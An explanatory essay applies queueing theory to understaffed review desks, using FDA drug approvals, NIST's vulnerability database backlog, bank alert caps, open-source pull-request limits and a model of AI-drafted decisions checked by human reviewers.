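These are reviewers on duty. If each is away one working day in ten, ten people on the payroll provide nine on average, but on about one day in four fewer than nine would come in. With eleven on the payroll, that happens about one day in eleven. (This assumes that absences are independent. A manager who schedules holidays can do better, and a flu outbreak will do worse.)

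### Why large teams need less headroom

For a quick estimate, one can use the square-root staffing rule:

n ≈ a + β√a.

The number β sets the quality of service. When β is 0.5, a reviewer is free immediately for about half of all requests. At the approval desk, √a is 2.58, so the rule gives 6.67 + 1.29 = 7.96, which rounds up to eight reviewers.

| Requests per day | Load | Reviewers on duty | Headroom above the load | Mean wait |
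|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.67 | 8 | 20% | 2.4 minutes |
| 4,000 | 66.7 | 71 | 6.5% | 41 seconds |
| 40,000 | 667 | 680 | 2% | 13 seconds |

Ten times as many requests need only about three times as much headroom, because bursts from some agents coincide with lulls from others. If a reviewer were always free, the number of requests in progress would have a standard deviation of √a, where a is the average number in progress. The standard deviation would be 2.6 for an average of 6.7 and 8.2 for an average of 66.7.

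Combining desks saves more reviewers when the promise is strict. A single desk with 4,000 requests a day needs 72 reviewers to start on 98% of them within four minutes. Ten separate desks with 400 requests each would need 100 in total.

The rule assumes that agents send their requests independently. If a software update makes every agent ask for permission at 9:00, the burst at the larger desk is ten times as big, because busy and quiet agents no longer offset each other. The rule also assumes that any reviewer can take any request, so a team of specialists needs more spare capacity.

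### Clearing the backlog

The 2,000 requests already waiting contain 12,000 minutes of work, which would take one reviewer about 33 days. The permanent team may have enough spare capacity to clear them. Seven reviewers would clear the backlog in 100 working days, eight in 25, and nine in about 14. A desk that hires nine to keep its four-minute promise may therefore need no temporary staff.

To clear the backlog in a chosen number of days T, the desk needs

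reviewers = (λ + backlog/T) / (requests one reviewer can decide in a day).

For ten days that is (400 + 200)/60 = 10 reviewers.

At $267 a day per reviewer, clearing the backlog costs about $8,900 whether it takes ten days or 100. But a backlog that shrinks steadily from 2,000 requests to zero averages 1,000, so users wait a total of 10,000 request-days if clearing it takes ten days and 100,000 if it takes 100. Clearing it quickly is therefore better, provided that the extra reviewers are as good as the regular ones.

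### What an extra reviewer is worth

Another reviewer pays for themselves if

λ × (reduction in mean wait) × (cost of an hour's wait) > the reviewer's daily pay.

If lateness causes the harm, one can count late starts instead of hours. The table shows both for the approval desk, where a start is late if the wait is more than four minutes.

| Change in staff | Waiting saved per day | Worth it if an hour's wait costs more than | Late starts avoided per day | Worth it if a late start costs more than |
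|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 87 hours | $3 | 188 | $1.42 |
| 8 to 9 | 10.6 hours | $25 | 61 | $4.36 |
| 9 to 10 | 3.3 hours | $81 | 19 | $14 |

If every waiting request leaves an employee idle at $50 an hour, it is worth hiring a ninth reviewer but not a tenth. If the agents move on to other tasks while they wait, even the eighth may be hard to justify. The table leaves out the seventh because with only six reviewers the wait keeps growing. The desk therefore has to hire a seventh whatever the cost, unless it turns requests away or automates some of them.

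### Did hiring speed up US drug review?

All of this assumes that more reviewers shorten waits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, has a long enough record to test this assumption.

In the late 1980s the FDA took 29 months on average to review a drug application, and its backlog included antibiotics and treatments for heart failure and AIDS. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the US health department's policy office, attributes the delays mainly to limited budgets. Companies were losing sales and patients were waiting for treatment, so the industry, with support from patient advocates, agreed to pay for faster reviews.

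The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted time limits. According to FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025), fees covered 7% of the program's spending in 1993 and 78% in 2024. The FDA now aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new compounds within 12 months of submission, and on 90% of priority ones within eight months.

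The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, credits the fee program with a 50% increase in speed. But the law introduced the money and the time limits at the same time, so comparing the years before and after it doesn't show which of them made reviews faster.

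Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) compared the review times of 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 with the number of FDA staff at the time, and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The source of the money seemed to matter much less than the amount. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) adds that federal funding had already been increasing staff rapidly for about five years before PDUFA took effect, and that approval times had begun to drop then too. The researchers estimated that with 1980 staffing levels the average approval time would have stayed at around 24 months, instead of falling to about 14 by the late 1990s.

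The early growth in staff is the best evidence in the study, because it came before the FDA had any deadlines to meet. The study also controlled for each drug's disease and each company's sales, recent submissions and lobbying budget. But it is observational, and staff numbers rose almost throughout the period, so the effect of anything else that improved steadily, such as computers or the quality of applications, could be mistaken for an effect of hiring. If staffing varied mainly from year to year, the 843 applications provide only about 24 observations of it.

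The saving of 3.3 months per 100 employees also cannot hold at every staffing level. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which at that rate would have cut reviews by 45 months, more than the average review had ever taken in these figures. Not all of those employees reviewed applications, but queueing theory predicts diminishing returns anyway, because adding a reviewer shortens waits much more when the existing reviewers are nearly overloaded than when they have spare capacity. Chemists, toxicologists and physicians can also work on one application at the same time, so some of the gain may have come from shorter reviews instead of shorter queues.

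Even a much smaller effect could be worth paying for. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives total spending of $1.76 billion for 5,153 staff-years, or about $341,000 each, so 100 more staff would cost $34 million a year. The FDA accepted 128 applications for review in fiscal 2024. If each took 3.3 months less, each month saved per application would cost about $81,000, or about $810,000 if the effect today were only a tenth as large. A drug with annual sales of $120 million earns $10 million in a month, although the value of a month to patients depends on the drug.

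### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter's 2003 study measured the speed of decisions but not their quality. His later work suggests that the time limits may have harmed decision quality.

In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved close to the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including market withdrawals and label changes (Harvard News Office, 2008). The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe "black box" warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections can change the result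 a lot.

A larger study from 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the fee law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law.

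They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high as for the others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges, calculated from the standard errors, of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

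One explanation is that the FDA settles the wording of a drug's label at the end of a review, so reviewers who run short of time may leave out a warning or restriction that doctors need. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to judge and cause more problems. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for each drug's disease, novelty and priority status, but no study can control for every difference between drugs. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found more errors in the data. After they corrected these and added further controls, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The evidence that approvals bunch together is much stronger than the evidence of harm.

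Bunching also occurs where no one has set a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a formal annual quota would not explain a rush in December.

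Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects. The evidence is stronger for Europe than for the United States, where the estimate with full controls is significant only at the 10% level. The difference remained in the American data after allowing for market size, which matters because widely used drugs attract more reports whether or not they are dangerous. December drugs were no more novel than others, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies timed risky applications to come due in December. In years when December's share of approvals was unusually high, each December drug also had more reported problems, as one would expect if regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews.

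If this explanation is right, abolishing the FDA's official time limits would not stop reviewers from hurrying, because they hurry before holidays too. The study doesn't show that the official limits are harmless. It also doesn't settle whether patients are worse off overall, since faster approvals might do some good if regulators are normally too cautious.

If a desk has too few reviewers, they may meet its promised response time by cutting reviews short. For example, if the approval desk promised a decision within ten minutes but had only seven reviewers, they could meet the target by approving requests they hadn't read. A manager can check for this by having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of decisions, some made just before the limit and some well before it.

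### Staff cuts at the FDA

The FDA lost a large part of its staff in 2025, which tested whether losing staff slows reviews. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the drug center had 6,058 employees at the end of the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and 5,044 at the end of that fiscal year. However, the net losses it lists for the last three quarters total 1,107, which would leave 4,951. The lower figure fits the loss of about 18% given in an opinion piece in BioSpace, an industry news site.

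Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the cuts had not affected scientific reviewers and that the agency was on track to meet all its targets, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. But the share of decision dates the FDA missed later rose to 11% in the third quarter of 2025, from an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. RBC also found that the FDA completed 78% of approvals on time in the second half of 2025, down from 85–90% in the past, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, but by the end of September 2025 it could meet at most eight for applications received in fiscal 2025.

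Even so, the slowdown was much smaller than expected from the 2003 estimate. At 3.3 months per 100 staff, losing 1,107 people would add three years to the average review. But the FDA approved 56 novel therapies in 2025, only three fewer than the year before, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). Many of the people who left were not reviewers, and those who stayed may have put off other work. It was also too early to see the full effect. A backlog takes time to build, and most of the losses came between July and September 2025, when reviewers had already done much of the work on that year's approvals.

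The change barely shows in the annual staffing total. The FDA counted 5,153 staff-years of drug review in fiscal 2025, up from 5,001 in 2024, although the drug center's share fell from 3,528 to 3,487. People who left in September still counted for most of the year, and approved leave counted as time worked. Estimating capacity for the following year would require the number of reviewers at work on its first day.

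A shortage of reviewers may also affect application deadlines last. The FDA had trouble scheduling meetings with companies long before the cuts. It aims to schedule 90% of them on time, but for one common type it managed only 63% to 80% in fiscal 2018 to 2024. It met most of its review goals over the same period. Meeting requests had grown by 58% since the mid-2010s. A company that needs the FDA's advice before starting a trial also has to wait for a meeting, and review times don't include that wait.

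### When hiring is slow

After the cuts, the FDA had trouble hiring reviewers even when it had money for them. The fees include an amount for adding reviewers as the workload grows, but by the end of fiscal 2025 the drug center had filled only one of the four positions this money was meant to cover. Unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million during the year, according to the FDA. The agency had also cut its central personnel office by about 30%, which left fewer people to do the hiring, according to the opinion piece in BioSpace. In November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

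Hiring at the FDA was slow even in calmer times. *FDA Workforce Problems Include Long Hiring Cycle, Large Temporary Staff*, an older Citeline article, reports that it took about six months to bring an employee on board. An agency that waits for a backlog before advertising a job therefore gets no help for about half a year, and then has to train the new employee.

Training delays the benefit of hiring a reviewer. Suppose the approval desk has seven reviewers and a backlog of 2,000, and hires an eighth. For the first 20 days, the new reviewer works at half speed and decides 30 requests a day, but a colleague spends half of each day teaching and so decides 30 fewer. The backlog shrinks by 20 a day, as it would have without the new hire. After that it shrinks by 80 a day, so clearing it takes 40 days instead of the 25 it would take if the new reviewer needed no training. If the colleague spent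 more than five-sixths of each day teaching, the backlog would grow at first.

Some expertise takes much longer to acquire. A toxicologist needs years of education before the FDA can begin to train them, and a pull request may have to wait for one of the few programmers who know the code. Adding general reviewers does little to shorten these queues unless they can take over some of the specialists' other work. Higher pay can attract a specialist from another employer, but if every agency needs the same few people, it moves the shortage to another agency.

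For a temporary backlog, overtime is often faster than hiring. If the seven reviewers each worked an extra hour a day, they could decide 70 more requests a day and clear the 2,000 in about 22 days, without recruiting or training anyone. They would also be more tired, so it would be wise to keep checking a sample of their decisions.

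## Limiting and ordering cases when staff cannot keep pace

A review team that cannot hire fast enough has to choose which cases to review first and which to leave unreviewed. Changing the order costs little because it requires no new staff, but it doesn't increase the number of cases the team can review.

Take the single reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, with a mean wait of 54 minutes. Suppose a third of the requests are urgent and go ahead of the rest, although the reviewer always finishes the request already open. An urgent request waits only for the open request and for other urgent ones, so its mean wait is

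D₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁) = 5.4/0.7 ≈ 7.7 minutes.

Here R is again the average time left on the open request, and ρ₁ is the utilization that urgent requests alone would cause, 0.3. Ordinary requests also have to let later urgent ones pass, and their mean wait is

D₂ = D₁/(1 − ρ) = 7.7/0.1 ≈ 77 minutes.

The average wait over all requests is still 54 minutes. If users labeled nine in ten requests urgent, those would wait 28 minutes on average and the others almost five hours, so the label would be much less useful to the people who used it.

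When requests exceed capacity, the shortage falls first on the lowest-priority class. Suppose the approval desk, which can review 360 requests a day, gets 200 urgent, 170 ordinary and 30 low-priority requests a day. The urgent and ordinary requests add up to 370, so the ordinary queue grows by 10 a day and reviewers never reach the low-priority requests. The manager could reserve 30 reviews a day for them, but the ordinary queue would then grow by 40 a day. If nobody will ever decide a request, it is better to tell the user on the first day, while they can still find another way to do the task.

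### Ranking by cost of delay and handling time

Urgency alone is a poor guide to the order, because a long case holds up everyone behind it. A better rule is to rank cases by

cost of delay per hour / handling time

and take the highest first. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay and μ is the number of cases a reviewer can finish per unit of time.

Suppose a payment costs $30 for each hour it waits and takes 6 minutes to review, while a database change costs $60 an hour and takes 30 minutes. Dividing hourly cost by review minutes gives the payment a score of 30/6 = 5 and the database change a score of 60/30 = 2. If the reviewer takes the payment first, the database change waits 6 minutes, which costs $6. In the opposite order, the payment waits 30 minutes, which costs $15. The payment should therefore go first, even though delaying it costs half as much per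 hour.

The same comparison works for any two neighboring cases in a queue, A and B, because swapping them changes no other case's wait. Taking A first makes B wait for A's handling time, which causes harm equal to B's harm per hour of delay times A's handling time. Switching A and B in that calculation gives the harm from taking B first. A should go first if its harm per hour of delay divided by its handling time is higher than B's.

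The rule assumes that each hour of waiting does as much harm as the last. A train fare that expires at noon is an exception, since waiting does no harm until noon and no further harm afterwards. Reviewers should skip such a case if they can't decide it before the deadline. The rule also depends on honest estimates, and users who report how much a delay would harm them have a reason to exaggerate.

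### The National Vulnerability Database

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. New entries come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each flaw an identifier. NIST's analysts add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams use these details to find and fix the flaws in their systems.

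NIST analyzed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But 48,171 arrived, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so utilization (arrivals divided by entries analyzed) was about 1.15 and the backlog grew. NIST says submissions increased 263% between 2020 and 2025, but it may have meant 163%, because the CVE list gained about 18,300 entries in 2020 and 48,171 is 263% of that.

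The backlog began with a lapsed contract for analysis, not a surge. Analysis almost stopped in February 2024 as a result, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST hired a new contractor in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

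NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Inspector General's office calculated that this required about 6,200 analyses a month, but NIST had never completed more than 5,000. Even with every analyst trained and working on nothing else, it could have done about 5,300. By the clearance formula, 6,200 a month for four months implies about 2,950 new entries a month, so a full team would have missed the deadline but could have cleared the backlog in about five and a half months.

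A rate of 5,300 a month is 63,600 a year, well above the number of entries that arrived in 2025. If that estimate is right, NIST's shortage that year came partly from how it used its analysts, who also answered e-mails, worked on another program, and calculated severity scores for flaws that someone else had already scored. NIST accepted the office's recommendations but objected that the report did not account for NIST's legal duties and loss of funding.

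The size of the team is uncertain. The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026) quotes a senior leader of the database as saying that the staff had stayed at 21 people, apparently referring to the period of the 2024 crisis. Just Security (2026) gives 21 as the number of analysts. If 21 analysts did all the work in 2025, each handled about 2,000 entries, or eight per working day.

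### The decision to analyze only some entries

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026), it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. NIST still lists other flaws in the database but labels them "Not Scheduled". Users can e-mail NIST to request an analysis.

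NIST also moved every unanalyzed entry from before March 1, 2026 into the new category. It did not announce how many there were, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had counted over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The move reduced the official backlog without NIST analyzing any more entries. Jon Boyens, the acting head of the division that runs the database, had already discouraged the word "backlog" for these entries, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

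Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, followed the entries published between April 15 and June 15.

| Entries published in the two months | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13,441 | 100% |
| Given priority | 8,342 | 62% |
| Given priority and analyzed | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given priority and still waiting | 1,583 | 12% |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |

Bos wrote this for a company that sells the missing details, so the company has an interest in finding gaps. The median time to analysis was under four days in May and under two in June, but those figures leave out entries still waiting. The 1,583 waiting entries in the table amount to almost 12 days' worth of priority entries.

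NIST analyzed about 3,400 of these new entries a month, close to its monthly average for all entries in 2025. The new rule changed which entries NIST analyzed but did not visibly increase how many, and a priority class that contains 62% of all cases leaves little room for the number of cases to grow. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by November 18. If 62% of them qualified as priorities, NIST would have about 5,900 priority entries a month, more than even the full team in the Inspector General's estimate could handle.

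The increase also seems to be accelerating. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports over 67,000 entries by mid-September. If the two counts are comparable, entries arrived about twice as fast in the two months between them as earlier in the year. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize the database, including through automation, with replies due by October 13 (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

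### Which flaws could not wait

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have already used. A delay in analyzing one of these flaws can do harm immediately, and federal agencies must fix them by a set deadline. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes a limit of two weeks, but agencies had only until November 23, 2026 to deal with four flaws that CISA added on November 20, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*.

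The Inspector General's office examined 226 such flaws that still needed analysis when CISA listed them between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST was late for 34% of them, by the office's own standard of one working day. These flaws averaged only about ten a month, while NIST was analyzing thousands, so a shortage of analysts can't explain the delays, except perhaps during the weeks when work had almost stopped. NIST had told analysts which flaws to put first but not how soon to finish. It has since promised to analyze newly listed flaws within a day.

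NIST said the backlog it set aside in April contained nothing from CISA's catalog, but attackers could still have been exploiting some of those flaws. The catalog had 1,559 entries in April, while the security company Flashpoint had counted over 7,000 exploited flaws, according to jericho.blog (2026). More than 800 exploited flaws had no CVE identifier.

Severity scores are a poor substitute for evidence of attacks. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, found signs of exploitation for only 626 of 54,012 flaws that scored at least 9 out of 10. Of 1,733 flaws with confirmed exploitation, 188 scored below 7, so a team that fixed only flaws scored 7 or higher would have missed them. Most flaws seem able to wait, but nobody can be sure which ones, because attackers may exploit a flaw next month that they ignore today.

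### When demand keeps compounding

If each analyst handled 2,000 entries a year, NIST would need about 50 analysts for 100,000 entries. That is a small team for a national agency, so hiring could solve the problem for one year. But if submissions doubled every year, NIST would need 100 analysts the next year and 200 the year after.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) derives a limit on admissions for any institution where anyone may submit cases and reviewers are responsible for what they approve. Let K be the review time available in each period and W the review time that all cases submitted in that period would need. To keep its backlog bounded, the institution can admit cases needing no more than K of review time per period on average, however much work people submit. The share of submitted work it can admit is therefore at most K/W, which falls toward zero if W grows by a fixed percentage each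 year while K stays the same.

Suppose the approval desk has eight reviewers, who can decide 480 requests a day, and requests grow by 30% a year from 400.

| Year | Requests per day | Largest share eight reviewers can take | Reviewers needed to take them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100% | 7 |
| 1 | 520 | 92% | 9 |
| 3 | 879 | 55% | 15 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 32% | 25 |
| 10 | 5,514 | 9% | 92 |
| 20 | 76,020 | 0.6% | about 1,270 |

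The reviewers decide as many requests in year 20 as in year 1, but those requests are a smaller share of the total. Turning away thousands of requests would do little harm if they were near-duplicates, but could do a lot if they were real security flaws.

Adding staff at a steady pace only postpones the overload. With eight reviewers, requests exceed capacity after about eight months. Adding two reviewers every year extends that to about two years and seven months. Naito shows that at 30% growth, doubling capacity at the start delays the overload by 2.6 years, and even permanently cutting the workload by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

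When software generates the cases, the strongest argument against relying on hiring is that an agent can produce a thousand more requests at almost no cost, while each new reviewer has to be found, paid and trained. Hiring keeps up only if the number of reviewers grows by at least the same percentage each year as the work.

The mathematics is sound, but its premise is open to doubt. No quantity grows by 30% a year forever, and the evidence Naito cites for rapid growth includes sudden jumps, such as when Japan's patent office received 2.7 times as many applications in one month as in the month before. An institution can meet a single jump by hiring. The number of cases can also fall, as it did in the immigration courts. The result also assumes that review time per case doesn't shrink, which depends partly on how much of the work can be automated. The argument is most convincing for the next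 few years at an institution where submissions are already growing faster than it can train people.

### Limiting what people may submit

Naito proposes limiting the flow of submissions without judging their quality, since judging would use up the time the limit is meant to save. The institution would estimate the work each submission involves from things a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims. Ordinary submissions would go straight into the queue. For very long or numerous ones, a person with a verified identity would have to wait before each could enter. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because rich submitters could pay a fee that would exclude many others.

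Submitters adapt to such rules. In 2008, the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims, and applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. Applications have grown longer at offices that charge for claims but hardly at all for length. In Naito's simulation, limits postpone overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but this advantage disappears in most simulated cases if the limits' effect on the workload fades within about six years. The simulation uses assumed values, so the three-year figure is an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast.

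The maintainers of Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, tried simpler limits in 2026. Their open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, according to Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. Lamb, who reviews code for the project, believes most of the new ones came from short instructions to AI agents, with little human checking. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb had felt that the effort of writing a pull request earned someone a review, but this stopped being practical once pull requests took far less effort to create than to review.

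The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. It declines work from unsupervised agents, and maintainers are quicker to close pull requests when the author ignores comments or pastes in an agent's reply. Maintainers also moved automatic tests to the contributors' own computing allowance. Tests had taken more than seven hours to start on some days, and the project's own test runs now take minutes again.

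The tests got faster because the project moved the work elsewhere. The number of open pull requests was still climbing on December 1. A limit of three per person does not cap the total when more people keep arriving, and the number of first-time contributors each month more than tripled between June and October. If 200 new people opened three each, the project would have 600 more to review. The limits may still have slowed the increase, but nobody can measure that without knowing what would have happened without them.

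Lamb thinks the limit also makes contributors decide which of their changes matter most, which helps maintainers decide where to spend their time. Lamb has also become quicker to ask for improvements before accepting a change. In one case, this reduced more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 that were easy to understand. Asking for clearer work takes reviewers' time at first, but it can leave less code to maintain.

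### How a shorter queue attracts cases

Limits and long waits both discourage people from submitting cases, so shortening a wait can bring some of those cases back. Suppose the approval desk can decide 400 requests a day, receives 400, and has a backlog of 2,000 and a wait of five days. The manager raises capacity to 440 and expects to clear the backlog in 2,000/40 = 50 working days. But some users had been doing tasks by hand to avoid the wait. If each day off the wait brings in 20 more requests a day, arrivals reach 440 when the wait has fallen to three days, and it falls no further. The backlog settles at

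3 × 440 = 1,320 requests.

To eliminate the wait in this example, the desk would need capacity for more than 500 requests a day.

The extra capacity has cut waits by 40% and allowed the desk to decide 40 more requests a day. Those additional requests may be important ones that users had given up on, or trivial ones that they used to settle themselves. A manager can find out by asking a sample of users what they would have done if the wait had stayed at five days. Adding capacity in steps and counting arrivals after each step is also sensible, since it is hard to predict how users will respond.

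Long waits deter software agents much less than they deter people. A person who expects to wait five days may decide not to ask, while an agent can file the request and carry on with other work. If agents and people share one queue, the wait may therefore drive away mostly people. A limit on each user's open requests, including those from all their agents, would make the user choose which requests to file.

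### Open and concealed rationing

A desk that receives more cases than it can decide can either say which ones it will leave undecided or let the backlog produce long waits and hasty reviews. NIST let the backlog grow for two years. For several months in 2025, its public dashboard showed inaccurate figures for entries received and under analysis, and at the end of that year its latest statement about the backlog was over nine months old. After the April decision, Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck told The Hacker News (2026) that NIST was now setting expectations clearly and publicly. Users who know that NIST will not analyze an entry can look for the details elsewhere.

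Banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the government. Software flags unusual transactions, and each alert becomes a case for an investigator. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank, a subsidiary of US Bancorp, capped the number of alerts based on the size of its staff rather than the level of risk, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Officials at the bank deliberately hid the cap from its main regulator, and one employee left references to limited resources out of the minutes of a meeting.

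The bank knew the caps were missing suspicious transactions because its staff had investigated samples that fell outside them. These investigations regularly showed that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and in some tests as many as 80%. Employees asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests. When it later reexamined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports of suspicious activity.

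In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million to settle the criminal case. U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total, including penalties from other agencies, at $613 million. Hiring more investigators would also have been expensive, but unlike the penalties, it would have paid for investigations.

The caps kept the number of alerts in the investigators' queue within capacity, so someone who counted only those alerts could have concluded that the bank had enough staff. Detecting this kind of shortage requires counting cases before any filter removes them. Publishing the caps would not have made them lawful, though, since an examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

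Any team that turns cases away can use the test the bank abandoned. For example, NIST could analyze 100 randomly chosen "Not Scheduled" entries a month, which would take about 3% of its capacity at the 2025 rate. If many of them affected widely used products, NIST would know that its rule was excluding entries it should analyze.

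## Using automation to add review capacity

If a desk can neither hire fast enough nor turn cases away, it can have software do part of each review. For example, an AI system could read every request to the approval desk and draft a decision with reasons for a reviewer to check. The draft takes seconds, but the requests are waiting for people, so the queue depends on how many minutes of human work each request still needs, including time spent fixing mistakes the reviewer missed.

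### Counting the human minutes

Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that handles some cases by hand and the rest with AI assistance. On the AI-assisted route, the average human work per case is

τ_A = r + p × F,

where r is the time a reviewer spends checking the draft, p is the probability that an error gets past the check, and F is the average time it takes to fix such an error later. Longer checks lower p, but with diminishing returns, because each extra minute catches a fixed share of the errors that remain.

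Suppose one draft in five is wrong, every 1.25 minutes of checking catches half of the remaining errors, and reviewers need 30 minutes to repair each missed error.

| Time checking a draft | Requests with an escaped error | Repair time, averaged over all requests | Total human work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1.25 minutes | 10% | 3 minutes | 4.25 minutes |
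| 2.5 minutes | 5% | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 3.75 minutes | 2.5% | 0.75 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

Approving the drafts unread would take as much human time as judging every request by hand. (The table counts only reviewers' time. If an escaped error also sends money to the wrong account, longer checks may be worth it.)

A desk that logged only its checks would have no record of the time spent repairing errors. If another department made the repairs, the desk's log would show 2.5 minutes per request, or none if reviewers stopped checking. Its queue would shrink because part of the work had moved to that department.

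### How many cases must take the AI route

The desk's six reviewers can afford 5.4 minutes per request, and handling one by hand takes 6. Bartolucci and Vivo give two conditions for AI to rescue an overloaded queue. The AI-assisted route must need less human work than the manual one, and enough cases must take it. The share has to be more than

(τ_H − b) / (τ_H − τ_A),

where τ_H is the human work per case by hand and b is the amount the team can afford. If AI-assisted requests cost 4 minutes each, this is 0.6/2, so more than 30% of requests must take that route. If half of them do, the average falls to 5 minutes and the desk can decide 432 requests a day. If all of them do, it can decide 540, as many as nine reviewers could decide by hand.

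If AI-assisted requests take 5.5 minutes, the AI saves 0.5 minutes per request, but the desk is short by 0.6. The formula gives 0.6/0.5, or 120%, so even using AI on every request would not be enough. This could happen if 40% of the drafts were wrong instead of 20%, since 10% would then get past a 2.5-minute check. Slower checks would help more here than faster ones, though a manager might want reviewers to speed up. With 3.75-minute checks, escaped errors fall back to 5% and the total falls to 5.25 minutes, which is enough to stop the backlog growing if more than 80% of requests are AI-assisted.

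In this model, raising the share of cases that take the AI route either always shortens the wait or always lengthens it, so a mixture of the two routes never gives the shortest wait. At a desk that is overloaded without AI, the wait keeps falling until every case takes the AI route. But the model treats all cases alike. If the AI drafts good decisions on payments and poor ones on database changes, the desk should use it only for payments.

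### When average work falls but waits rise

Ending an overload depends only on the average amount of human work. Once the queue is stable, the wait also depends on how much handling times vary, as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula shows. AI assistance can lower the average and increase the variation, because most cases need only a short check and a few need a long repair. Applying the formula to both routes, Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI shortens the mean wait only if

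(1 + V_A)/(1 + V_H) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H),

where V is the squared coefficient of variation of the human work per case and ρ is the utilization if all cases took that route. The left side measures how much less predictable the work becomes. The right side is how much of this the queue can absorb. It is larger when the AI saves more time or when the manual queue is closer to overload.

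A single reviewer might need exactly six minutes to handle each request by hand. Two AI systems could each cut that to an average of four minutes, including 2.5 minutes to check each request and the time spent on later repairs. One request in 20 needs a 30-minute repair under the first system, while one in 100 needs a 150-minute repair under the second.

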